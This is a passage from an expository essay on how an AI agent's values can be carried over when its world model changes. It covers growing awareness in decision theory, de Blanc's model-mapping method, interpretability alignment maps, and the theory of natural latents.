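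Suppose the box might also contain a small diamond, with a desirability of 0.5, and the first two possibilities remain equally likely. The same four numbers still meet the conditions, and the small diamond has a desirability of 0.5 in both versions. Suppose also that the machine's better model gives one box a 60 percent chance of holding a large diamond and a 40 percent chance of being empty. With the original desirabilities, this box is worth 0.6, which is more than a guaranteed small diamond. With the transformed ones, it is worth 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so the small diamond is better. Both sets of desirabilities fit the person's preferences equally well, so the machine can't determine from those preferences which box the person would want it to choose.

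The ambiguity in the probabilities disappears if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. The third condition then holds everywhere only if *c* = 0, which makes *d* = 1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the zero point and the unit of desirability can still change. But Broome finds it unclear what distinguishes such preferences. They can't have a best or worst proposition, but lacking both isn't sufficient. Savage's theory uniquely determines probabilities by using preferences over more gambles, including impossible ones. If designers can read an agent's probabilities directly, the simplest remedy may be to record them with its preferences.

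### New distinctions and new possibilities

A theory of refinement also has to cover distinctions the agent has never thought of. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, separate two ways an agent can become aware of new possibilities. Suppose you are deciding whether to see a film that you know will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. Realizing that the language might be easy or difficult refines your possibilities, while realizing that the film might be a drama expands them, because your list of genres was incomplete.

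Even for a refinement, the averaging rule limits the new desirabilities but doesn't determine them. Suppose our machine assigns a diamond a desirability of 10, then learns about isotopes and assigns a 20 percent probability to the diamond being carbon-14. It could give both kinds of diamond a desirability of 10. It could also give carbon-14 diamond 0 and ordinary diamond 12.5, which still average to 10 when weighted by probability. Or it could give carbon-14 diamond 0 and ordinary diamond 10, and lower the desirability of "diamond" to 8.

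Whether a new distinction matters is a question about values, and it can't be settled from the old desirabilities alone. Giving every new cell the old desirability is probably a safe default for isotopes, but a conservationist who did this would assign the same −2 to the moth that eats native plants and the moth that starves.

Refining one's values to fit a more detailed description of the world can be worthwhile. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) argues that refining values is different from acquiring better beliefs. It finds that in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, refining values almost certainly creates room for both to gain. For example, two people dividing a pile of diamonds might each want as many as possible. Once they learn to distinguish gems from industrial stones, they might discover that one wants jewelry and the other wants drill bits.

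### How much should stay the same?

Most of the literature on growing awareness is about beliefs. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that an agent should keep the relative probabilities of its old possibilities. If *P*<sup>+</sup> is its new probability function, then

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If you thought a German film was twice as likely as a French one, you should still think so after you remember that dramas exist. For values, Karni and Vierø assume that the agent ranks lotteries the same way whichever acts it is considering, so discovering a new act doesn't change how it ranks gambles over the outcomes it already knew. This keeps values stable by assumption, and doesn't specify how the agent should value an outcome it has just discovered.

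Richard Bradley defended a more general version in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). After a refinement, an agent's probabilities for the old, coarse propositions should stay the same. After an expansion, the agent should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences", as Mahtani quotes Bradley in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020). Bradley's rule therefore covers values as well as beliefs, but only for comparisons the agent could already make.

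Steele and Stefánsson argue that rational agents can break the rule for beliefs in both cases. In their example of an expansion, physicists considered special relativity for the first time and changed their relative confidence in hypotheses they already had about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. For a refinement, suppose you realize that films can have easy or difficult language. You expect easy language because the cinema's owner has simple tastes, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you now think a thriller is more likely than before.

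This can change desirabilities too. Suppose a thriller is worth 10 to you and a comedy 0, and you think they are equally likely, so going to the cinema is worth 5. You then consider whether the film's language will be easy or difficult. You give easy language a probability of 0.8, and you expect a thriller 70 percent of the time if the language is easy and 30 percent if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller rises to 0.62, and going to the cinema is now worth 6.2. You like thrillers no more than before, but a rule that froze the desirability of "going to the cinema" would wrongly keep it at 5.

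Steele and Stefánsson also reject a weaker principle they call Awareness Rigidity, which requires an agent to keep its old probabilities conditional on the truth lying within its old possibilities. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so the principle would keep all the old probabilities fixed, and the cinema example counts against it too. They leave open whether it holds for expansions. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they take an agent's basic values as given and leave the analysis of them to others.

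Bradley (2022) replies in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* that such examples combine two steps. First you become aware of a new possibility, which by itself gives you no reason to change your other opinions. If you discover that a third horse is running in a race, and know nothing about it, your relative confidence in the first two should stay the same. Then you may draw new inferences, and these can change anything. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because nothing seems to prompt it. Separating the steps still seems useful for keeping an agent's values stable, because it distinguishes a change in what the agent expects from a change in what it wants.

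### Which new proposition is the old one?

Mahtani presents a harder problem with two stories. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to it being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and raise the probability of "a tenant is singing" above 0.5.

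In the other story, you are about to see a coin toss, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You assign probability 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and the probability of a lion should fall.

The two stories start with the same pattern of probabilities but require different changes, so no rule based only on the old probabilities can give the right answer in both. Keeping every old ratio would be even worse, because the probability of the other tenant, or of Stonehenge, would have to be zero.

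The same problem arises for values. Suppose the diamond machine knows of only one crystal in which every carbon atom bonds to four others, the ordinary cubic form of diamond. "Cubic diamond" and "carbon bonded to four other carbons" then have the same desirability. The machine then discovers lonsdaleite, a rare mineral with the same kind of bonds in a hexagonal arrangement. Its old desirabilities don't determine whether lonsdaleite is as good as diamond or possibly worthless, because they are consistent with valuing either the bonds or the cubic crystal.

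Mahtani thinks the agent's existing dispositions supply the missing information. Someone visiting the flat for the first time would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend of Bob and the landlord would be astonished, even if neither had thought of the possibility before. Similarly, we might ask how the machine would have treated lonsdaleite if someone had shown it some. Bradley objects that a disposition isn't a justification. You might be disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about unfamiliar things whose names begin with "q", but that gives you no reason to think there's a 50 percent chance that quetzals can fly. A machine's untested response to lonsdaleite could be just as arbitrary.

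Another approach is to include "something else" in every list of possibilities, so that discovering a new possibility only splits one the agent already had. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all growth in awareness is refinement of this kind and that orthodox Bayesian theory can therefore handle it. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a proposition whose contents it can't specify. Values raise a more practical difficulty, because the agent would have to assign a desirability to "something else" before knowing whether it included the loss of native plants.

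Bradley accepts Mahtani's objection and answers that the agent has to choose an embedding before it applies any rule about ratios. An embedding maps each proposition in the old model to one in the new model. In the singer example, the old "Bob" maps to the new "Bob", and the other tenant is a new possibility. In the coin example, the old "tails" maps to "lion or Stonehenge". Bradley credits the idea to Joe Roussos, who develops it in *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024). There, the agent revises its possibilities in a separate stage, before it changes any probabilities.

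Choosing an embedding is a kind of rebinding, and Bradley acknowledges that nobody yet has a substantial account of what justifies choosing one over another. For the diamond machine, it means deciding whether the old word "diamond" now refers to the cubic crystal or to anything with the right bonds. Once somebody has decided, they can use the averaging rule to check the new desirabilities against the old ones. That check requires an exact counterpart for every old proposition, and a new model that only resembles the old one may not contain them all.

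## Can a map between two models carry values across?

When a new model only resembles the old one, its states may have no exact counterparts in the old model, but the agent can still look for the closest match. De Blanc proposed a procedure for this in 2011. It searches for a map from the new model's states to the old model's states, and the agent then values each new state as it valued the old state (or mixture of states) that the map assigns to it. The procedure works well on de Blanc's own example. Its main weakness is that two maps can fit the models equally well but give the agent opposite values.

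### De Blanc's method

De Blanc considers finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent performs an action and the model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation, with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

Such a model is a set of probability tables. If it has *n* states, each action *x* has an *n* × *n* transition matrix *T<sup>x</sup>*, whose column *j* lists the probabilities of the next states when the agent does *x* in state *j*. Column *j* of another matrix, *A*, lists the probabilities of the possible observations in state *j*. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

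The map *φ* runs from the new states to the old ones. This may seem backwards, but the utility function *U* takes old states as inputs, so the agent has to convert a new state into old terms before it can evaluate it. The map is stochastic, which means it can send a new state to a mixture of old ones. If *φ<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of old state *i* in the mixture for new state *j*, the translated utility is

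$$(U \circ \phi)(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U(i)$$

De Blanc wants *φ* to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the labels, *φ* should be an isomorphism, which pairs the states one to one and preserves all the probabilities. If the models are nearly isomorphic, *φ* should nearly be an isomorphism. De Blanc expects the last condition to be useful because two models of the same reality should both resemble that reality, and therefore each other. This seems optimistic, because the classical-atoms machine's giant-computer hypothesis predicts the same experimental results as quantum physics, but the two have very different contents.

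An isomorphism has an inverse, so the method also looks for a second map, *ψ*, from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as *φ*<sup>−1</sup>, although it need not be a true inverse.) Together the maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, you can translate the current state with *φ*, apply the old model's transition matrix, and translate the result back with *ψ*. So *ψT*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>*φ* should be close to *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup>, and *φT*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup>*ψ* should be close to *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>. The models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see, so *A*<sub>0</sub>*φ* should be close to *A*<sub>1</sub>, and *A*<sub>1</sub>*ψ* close to *A*<sub>0</sub>.

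De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For two matrices, it adds up the divergences of the columns:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j \sum_i P_{ij} \ln \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

This is zero if *Q* equals *P*, and infinite if *Q* rules out something that *P* allows. The method chooses *φ* and *ψ* to minimize

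$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

In words, this is the total error that each model makes when it stands in for the other, both about the effects of actions and about observations. (The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which makes the dimensions of the matrices disagree. The version here follows the paper's description in prose.)

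### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and a step into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the two inner places look the same and have identical columns in *A*<sub>0</sub>. In the old model's matrix for stepping right, the column for the second place has a 1 in its third row and zeros elsewhere, because a step right from there always leads to the third place.

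The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four places are 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, a map that is better than its close neighbors but not the best overall, and the program found several of these. The best map from ten runs was this:

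| New place | Where *φ* sends it in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| Left end | Left end |
| Second | Second |
| Middle | Second (0.503) and third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third |
| Right end | Right end |

The middle place splits almost evenly between the two old inner places, which makes sense because the corridor is symmetrical.

Since only the old right end had any utility, each new place's utility equals its share of the old right end, which gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent walks to the new right end, as most people would expect. (De Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it thought.) The agent's observations determine where *φ* sends the new right end. If *φ* sent it to any other old place, what the agent sees there would be impossible under the old model, and the divergence would be infinite.

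The map is less reliable for the inner places. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand at the old third place. The same map then gives the new places utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent prefers the fourth place and considers the middle about half as good. But the old third place was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, so the designers might have wanted the agent to be one step from the right, which is now the fourth place, or two steps from the left, which is now the middle. The map's utilities match neither goal, because under each goal the other place is worth nothing.

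The map also gets some movements wrong. A real step right from the middle place always leads to the fourth place. If you instead translate the middle place into the old model, step right there and translate back, you reach the fourth place with a probability of only 0.36 and the right end with a probability of about 0.50. Even without a step, a round trip from the middle place returns there only 28 percent of the time, so De Blanc overstates the match in describing the two maps as nearly inverse to each other. These errors don't affect the agent's choices here, because it plans with the new model and uses *φ* only to score the results.

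De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also doesn't cover models that are continuous or that divide time into steps of different lengths. De Blanc imagines programmers writing a utility function for one ontology they understand, then translating it automatically to a family of others before they turn the agent on.

### Two maps that fit perfectly

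A smaller example, made up for illustration, shows a problem that more computation wouldn't solve. A coin lies in a closed box, either heads up or tails up. The agent's only action turns the coin over, and the box looks the same either way:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the agent wants the coin to be heads up, so its utilities are 1 and 0. It then learns a new model from scratch, which has exactly the same form but no names for its two states. The identity map, which sends the first new state to heads and the second to tails, fits perfectly. So does the map *S* that swaps them, because

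$$S\,T\,S = T, \qquad A\,S = A$$

Both maps have a divergence of zero, the lowest possible. But the identity map gives the new states utilities of 1 and 0, while the swap gives them 0 and 1. An agent that picks the wrong map will want tails, and it can't detect the mistake using de Blanc's criterion.

A different measure of closeness wouldn't help, because De Blanc's first condition requires the map to ignore labels, and these two states differ only in their labels. The same thing happens whenever a relabeling *σ* of the new states leaves all of the new model's matrices unchanged. In that case, *φσ* and *σ*<sup>−1</sup>*ψ* fit exactly as well as *φ* and *ψ*.

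The agent could average the two maps, but then both states would be worth 0.5 and it would no longer care which side of the coin was up. It might be able to choose between the maps by matching its old beliefs about the coin to its new ones, but only if it considered one side more likely than the other in both models.

Larger models have fewer exact symmetries. In the corridor, for instance, the agent can't confuse the two ends because they look different. An agent with good sensors may therefore seldom face a perfect tie. But most of what people care about is latent, and observations constrain latent variables the least.

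### What structure leaves open

Philosophers of science have discussed the same difficulty for whole theories. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, asked when theories that agree about every possible observation are one theory in different words. According to De Haro (2021), in *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories*, Quine counted them as the same theory if switching predicates can make them identical. By this standard, a chemistry textbook that swapped the words "carbon" and "nitrogen" throughout would still contain ordinary chemistry. But a machine that took its chemistry from this book and kept its old goal of maximizing "carbon" would try to maximize nitrogen.

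Quine also allowed a translation to replace a single predicate with a complex formula. De Haro reports that Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson found this too liberal, because it counts some theories as equivalent when there is good reason to distinguish them. They preferred Clark Glymour's criterion, which requires translations in both directions, much as de Blanc requires both *φ* and *ψ*. De Haro thinks equivalent theories must also have the same interpretation, because two theories with the same form can be about different things. In the coin example, the agent is missing the interpretation.

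Real examples of rival theories that no observation could tell apart are scarce, and Quine left it open whether our best theory of the world has any such rivals. De Haro finds some among the dualities of modern physics, which map one entire theory onto another, but argues that they don't threaten a cautious scientific realist. A cautious scientist can decline to say which theory is right where the two differ, but an agent whose utility function depends on one of those differences has to act on some interpretation. Such rivals are also easier to find among an artificial agent's hypotheses than in physics, because an agent like AIXI considers every program, and many programs make the same predictions by different means.

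Hilary Putnam argued that even fixing which sentences are true wouldn't determine what our words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives his example of two invented properties, being a cat\* and being a mat\*. In the actual world, the cats\* are cherries and the mats\* are trees. Putnam defines the properties so that "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the possible worlds where "A cat is on a mat" is true. We could therefore reinterpret "cat" to mean cat\* and "mat" to mean mat\* without changing the truth of that sentence in any world, and we can reinterpret every other predicate in a similar way.

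To see how such tricks work within one world, take any one-to-one rearrangement *π* of its objects. Let the name of each object *a* refer to *π*(*a*) instead, and let each predicate apply to *π*(*x*) exactly when it used to apply to *x*. Then "*a* is a diamond" is true under the new scheme exactly when it was true under the old one.

This rearrangement need not change an agent's values. Because it is one to one, every world contains as many diamonds under the new scheme as under the old. A utility function that depends only on the number of diamonds therefore gives every world the same value as before, and the agent behaves the same. Swapping the two sides of the coin is worse, because it exchanges whole states of the world and not just the objects within them. Even if Putnam is right about reference, the agent could keep its values if it knew which new states correspond to which old ones.

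Many realists reply to Putnam that a word refers to a thing only if it stands in the right relation to it, perhaps a causal one. Putnam answers that this requirement is just more theory, whose words we can reinterpret like any others. David Lewis and Michael Devitt object that satisfying a requirement is different from making a sentence about it come out true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers seem to agree. Similarly, designers who wire part of a machine's memory to a diamond detector create a relation between the two, which is more than adding a sentence to the machine's theory. But they still have to choose the right relation, and it has to hold after the machine reorganizes its memory.

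An older argument by the mathematician M. H. A. Newman suggests that structure might tell us almost nothing. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we can know only the structure of the unobserved world. Newman objected in 1928 that if we know only that some relation arranges things in a certain structure, we know just their number, because we can define such a relation on any collection of the right size. Five pebbles in a bag have the structure of de Blanc's corridor if we call one of them the left end, another the second place, and so on. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) gives a precise version that holds the facts about observable things fixed. Even then, a theory's structure adds only a condition on how many unobservable things there are.

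Whether Newman's objection applies to maps between models depends on how we read the claim about structure. Lutz (2017) distinguishes two readings in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* If we know only that some suitable relations exist, we know only how many things there are. If we know a particular structure up to isomorphism, we know a great deal about how things are related, but not which thing is which. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also denies that structural knowledge is trivial. De Blanc's method fits the second reading, since *φ* has to respect transition matrices that the new model already contains. A ring of five places, for example, would fit the old corridor badly. Newman's objection becomes relevant when whoever is looking for the map can also decide afterwards what counts as a state of the new system.

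### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

Researchers who study neural networks have this freedom, because a network doesn't come with a list of its states and variables. They often use causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal activity has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. To test this, they run the network on one input, replace part of its activity with activity from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They use an alignment map to identify the part to replace. The map redescribes the activity in a layer as a new set of variables, some of which stand for variables in the algorithm.

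Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be as complicated as you like, any algorithm passes this test on any network that meets five fairly weak conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity can produce each possible output.
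4. The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Because each layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough map can do the algorithm's computation itself, then select a pattern of activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

The experiments suggest that even the fifth condition may not matter much. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the network has to name the recipient. With flexible maps, the algorithm passed the test perfectly on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. Linear maps, which can only rotate the activity, didn't come close to perfect until the model had finished training. But the flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the map's training data.

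Suppose designers want to attach a utility function to a network's "diamond" variable, and they find an alignment map under which some variable passes the test. If they put no limits on the map, this is little evidence that the network represents diamonds, because they might have found the same variable in an untrained network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this theorem to arguments by Putnam and John Searle that a lax enough definition of "implementing a computation" becomes trivial. They discuss several ways to restrict the maps:

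- Allow only linear maps. This suits networks that encode each concept as a direction in their activity, but some small networks demonstrably don't. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how far a linear map can stretch the activity, and points out that several maps can still fit.
- Allow only maps to natural variables, for which we would need a theory of what makes a variable natural.
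- Require independent grounds for thinking that a variable has the right content. For values this is nearly circular, because what the variable means is the thing the designers are trying to find out.
- Require the map to keep working on new cases. For example, if a child judges sameness of shapes and of faces with a single general algorithm, the same algorithm should also work for arrows.

Geiger and colleagues accept even an unrestricted map as a minimal account of implementation, because such a map gives an experimenter full control over the network in principle. They add that a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new situations. This seems the most useful restriction on a map that carries values, since an agent will apply its utility function to situations its designers never tested. But designers can check whether a map meets this restriction only in cases where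 they already know the right answer.

Restricting the maps to linear ones is not enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. They add a neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but connects to nothing later in the model, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. The combination passes the test as a variable that uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", even though the model contains no such variable.

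The same study includes a more realistic case, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that adds two-digit numbers. Researchers had suggested that the model might keep track of whether to carry a one. Using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, Sutter and colleagues found a variable that seemed to do this. But when they deleted the two dimensions of activity that the map relied on, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model wasn't using the variable to add.

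A map could mislead designers about diamonds in the same way. It might combine a direction that responds to diamonds with an unrelated one that controls the machine's output. The combined direction would pass the test even though the machine never used it to plan.

### An interpretation inside every hypothesis

De Blanc's agent looks for a map after it has a new model. Under Kosoy's proposal, discussed earlier as a flexible way to freeze an ontology, the agent can consider only hypotheses that come with a map.

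The map is the interpretation *ι<sub>h</sub>*, which sends the detailed states of a hypothesis *h* to the designer's fixed states without breaking the designer's loose laws. The designer also fixes a starting state, and the interpretation has to send the hypothesis's own starting state to it. If *r* is the designer's reward, the reward for a detailed state *s* is

$$r_h(s) = r(\iota_h(s))$$

This has the same form as de Blanc's *U*∘*φ*, but here the map is part of the hypothesis from the beginning.

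For example, in the corridor, the designer's states could be "at the right end", with a reward of 1, and "elsewhere", with a reward of 0. Under the loose laws, the agent sees the right end only when it is there, stepping right from elsewhere reaches the end with some probability between 0 and 1, and stepping right at the end keeps the agent there. Corridors with four, five or a thousand places all satisfy these laws if the last place counts as the right end. When the agent discovers the fifth place, it moves its probability from one hypothesis to another and has nothing to translate. The laws have to be loose because a law that one step right always reaches the end would rule out all of these corridors.

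The proposal guarantees that the reward has a value under every hypothesis the agent can consider, so the agent never faces an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense. It also solves the coin problem when the designer can specify the starting state. If the coin starts heads up, every interpretation must map the hypothesis's starting state to heads, so the other state must be tails.

The difficulty returns if someone puts the coin in the box out of sight and the designer's model leaves open which side is up. Both interpretations are then permissible, and as with the two hypotheses about moissanite, no evidence can change their relative probability. Suppose the agent starts 70 percent confident that the first state is heads and 30 percent confident that the second is. The first state will always be worth 0.7 to it and the second 0.3. The agent can at least decide, but its decision depends on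 probabilities that somebody chose in advance.

The designer partly controls how much depends on those initial probabilities. Stricter laws rule out more perverse interpretations, but they also rule out more hypotheses that might be true. If the laws barely constrained how diamond looks or behaves, nearly any state could count as full of diamond under some hypothesis. Giving simpler hypotheses more initial weight would help if a hypothesis's simplicity depended partly on how simple its interpretation was, for much the same reason that researchers restrict alignment maps.

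Kosoy agrees with Demski that a machine serving a person should adopt the person's initial probabilities as well as their utility function, so that using the machine makes sense from the person's own point of view. Kosoy argues that the machine could still do better than a person who already acts sensibly on the same probabilities, because it has different inputs and outputs. One of these can be a programmable computer, which in effect lets the machine consider more hypotheses than the person can.

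The drawback of this approach is that the ontological model can never change. If the designer's laws rule out diamond burning, the agent can't consider the true hypothesis that it burns. If the designer's states include only the amount of diamond, the agent can learn everything about isotopes but can't decide that a carbon-14 diamond matters less than an ordinary one of the same size. It also can't conclude that "diamond" was a poor way to divide up the world. These limits would matter less if the designer could choose concepts that any good model would contain. Wentworth's natural latents, which are variables that an agent can recover from several different observations, are an attempt to find such concepts.

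## Which concepts are guaranteed to reappear in another model?

If designers knew which concepts every good model contains, they could write a utility function in those terms and expect it to still apply when the model changes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some latent variables come close to being such concepts. If a latent variable meets two conditions, it is a function of the latent variables in any other model that makes the same predictions and fully explains how the observables depend on each other. De Blanc's method needs both models before it can look for a map between them, but this theorem also covers models that nobody has thought of yet. It therefore limits Quine's worry that theories with the same predictions can differ completely in their internal structure.

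### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who study the same two observables, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Each observable can be a large body of data, such as everything a camera records in an hour. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of values, but they explain the data with different latent variables (latents).

A latent *M* mediates between the observables if they are independent of each other once you know *M*:

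$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid m) = P(x_1 \mid m)\,P(x_2 \mid m)$$

So *M* accounts for all the information that one observable gives about the other. Suppose you roll a die with an unknown bias. A run of sixes makes further sixes more likely, because it suggests that the die is biased toward six. But someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about later rolls from earlier ones, so the bias is a mediator.

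A variable *R* is redundant if you can work it out from either observable alone. That is, there are functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> such that

$$R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

For example, if two small patches of a photograph both show a bicycle's frame, you can tell the bicycle's color from either patch.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> be the positions and velocities of the molecules in one small region, and *X*<sub>2</sub> the same for a region some distance away. Each region contains so many molecules that you can calculate the temperature very precisely from either one. Once you know the temperature, you can learn practically nothing about one region from the details of the other, because the molecules' chaotic motion has erased every other connection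 between the regions.

The two observables can also describe the same thing at different times. The natural latent is then whatever the thing conserves in between, provided that its later state doesn't depend on the rest of its earlier state. Observations of a stone in a vault this year and in ten years will agree about what it is made of, but the dust on it today doesn't help predict the dust on it then. This is encouraging for designers because people often care about things that last.

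### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The main step in the theorem is that if *M* is a mediator and *R* is redundant, then *M* determines *R*. When both conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

1. Fix a value *m* of the mediator. Given *m*, the observables are independent, so *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) are independent too.
2. Suppose that, given *m*, *R* has a probability *p* of taking some value *v*. Both functions equal *R*, so each of them takes the value *v* with probability *p*.
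3. Because the functions are independent given *m*, the chance that the first takes the value *v* and the second doesn't is *p*(1 − *p*).
4. But the functions always agree, so this chance has to be zero. That makes *p* either 0 or 1 for every *v*, which means that *R* has only one possible value given *m*.

Wentworth and Lorell explain the idea in terms of information flow. Anything that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> have in common has to pass through *M*. Both contain *R*, so *M* must contain it as well.

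Few latents meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem also allows for errors, which it measures in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The redundancy error *ε*<sub>red</sub> is the uncertainty about *R* that remains after you have seen one of the observables, and the mediation error *ε*<sub>med</sub> is the information that one observable still gives about the other when you know *M*. If *H*(*R* | *M*) is the uncertainty about *R* that remains when you know *M*, then

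$$H(R \mid M) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The 2 appears because the proof uses redundancy twice, once for each observable.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol doesn't know a coin's bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority side is nearly redundant, because the batches usually have the same majority. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

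Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within roughly 0.03, and about 6 percent of the possible biases lie that close to one half. For those coins the majority is close to a 50/50 guess, which has nearly one bit of uncertainty, so the average should be around 0.06 bits.

The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly close in this case.

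### Both halves of the translation theorem

Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent *L<sub>A</sub>* will be a function of Bob's latent *L<sub>B</sub>*, whatever latent Bob uses. Both latents are mediators, since each agent wants to explain how the observables depend on each other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

The "if" half follows at once. A natural latent is redundant, Bob's latent is a mediator, and a mediator determines anything redundant.

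The "only if" half holds because the guarantee has to cover every mediator Bob might choose. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent, which counts as a mediator because someone who already knows *X*<sub>1</sub> can't learn any more about it from *X*<sub>2</sub>. The guarantee then requires Alice's latent to be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. Bob could also use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so Alice's latent must be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> too. A latent that is a function of each observable is redundant, and Alice's was already assumed to be a mediator, so it is natural.

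The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent is a mediator. Otherwise she could pick a constant, such as the number 7, which is a function of anything Bob might use but explains nothing.

If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the same values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Alice and Bob don't have to agree about everything. A Newtonian and a relativist make different predictions about the orbit of Mercury, but they agree about the temperature of a cup of tea. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept will survive the next scientific revolution. If the concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world that the old theory predicts correctly, any new theory that explains all the interactions between those parts will contain it.

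They also give an informal reason to expect minds to use natural latents without trying to. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts one thing from another and can pass on only a little information will tend to pass on the latent. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must cope with losing some of its inputs will tend to track it.

### Moving a utility function to the other agent

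The theorem is about latents and doesn't mention utility, though Wentworth's 2024 essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* relates natural latents to the pointers problem. What it implies for values is an inference, but a short one. Let Alice be a person and Bob a machine, and suppose the person's utility function *U* depends only on the natural latent *L<sub>A</sub>*. By the theorem there is a function *g* such that *L<sub>A</sub>* = *g*(*L<sub>B</sub>*). The machine can therefore use

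$$U_B(\ell) = U(g(\ell))$$

where *ℓ* is a value of its own latent, and it will give every outcome the utility that the person gives it.

This has the same form as de Blanc's translated utility, but it avoids the problem of the coin in the closed box, where two maps fitted perfectly and gave the agent opposite values. Only one *g* is possible here. For a given value of its latent, the machine can predict *X*<sub>1</sub> and apply *f*<sub>1</sub> to the prediction, and the proof shows that this always gives the same answer. The theorem doesn't cover which side the coin is on, because the closed box looks the same either way and so that information isn't redundant.

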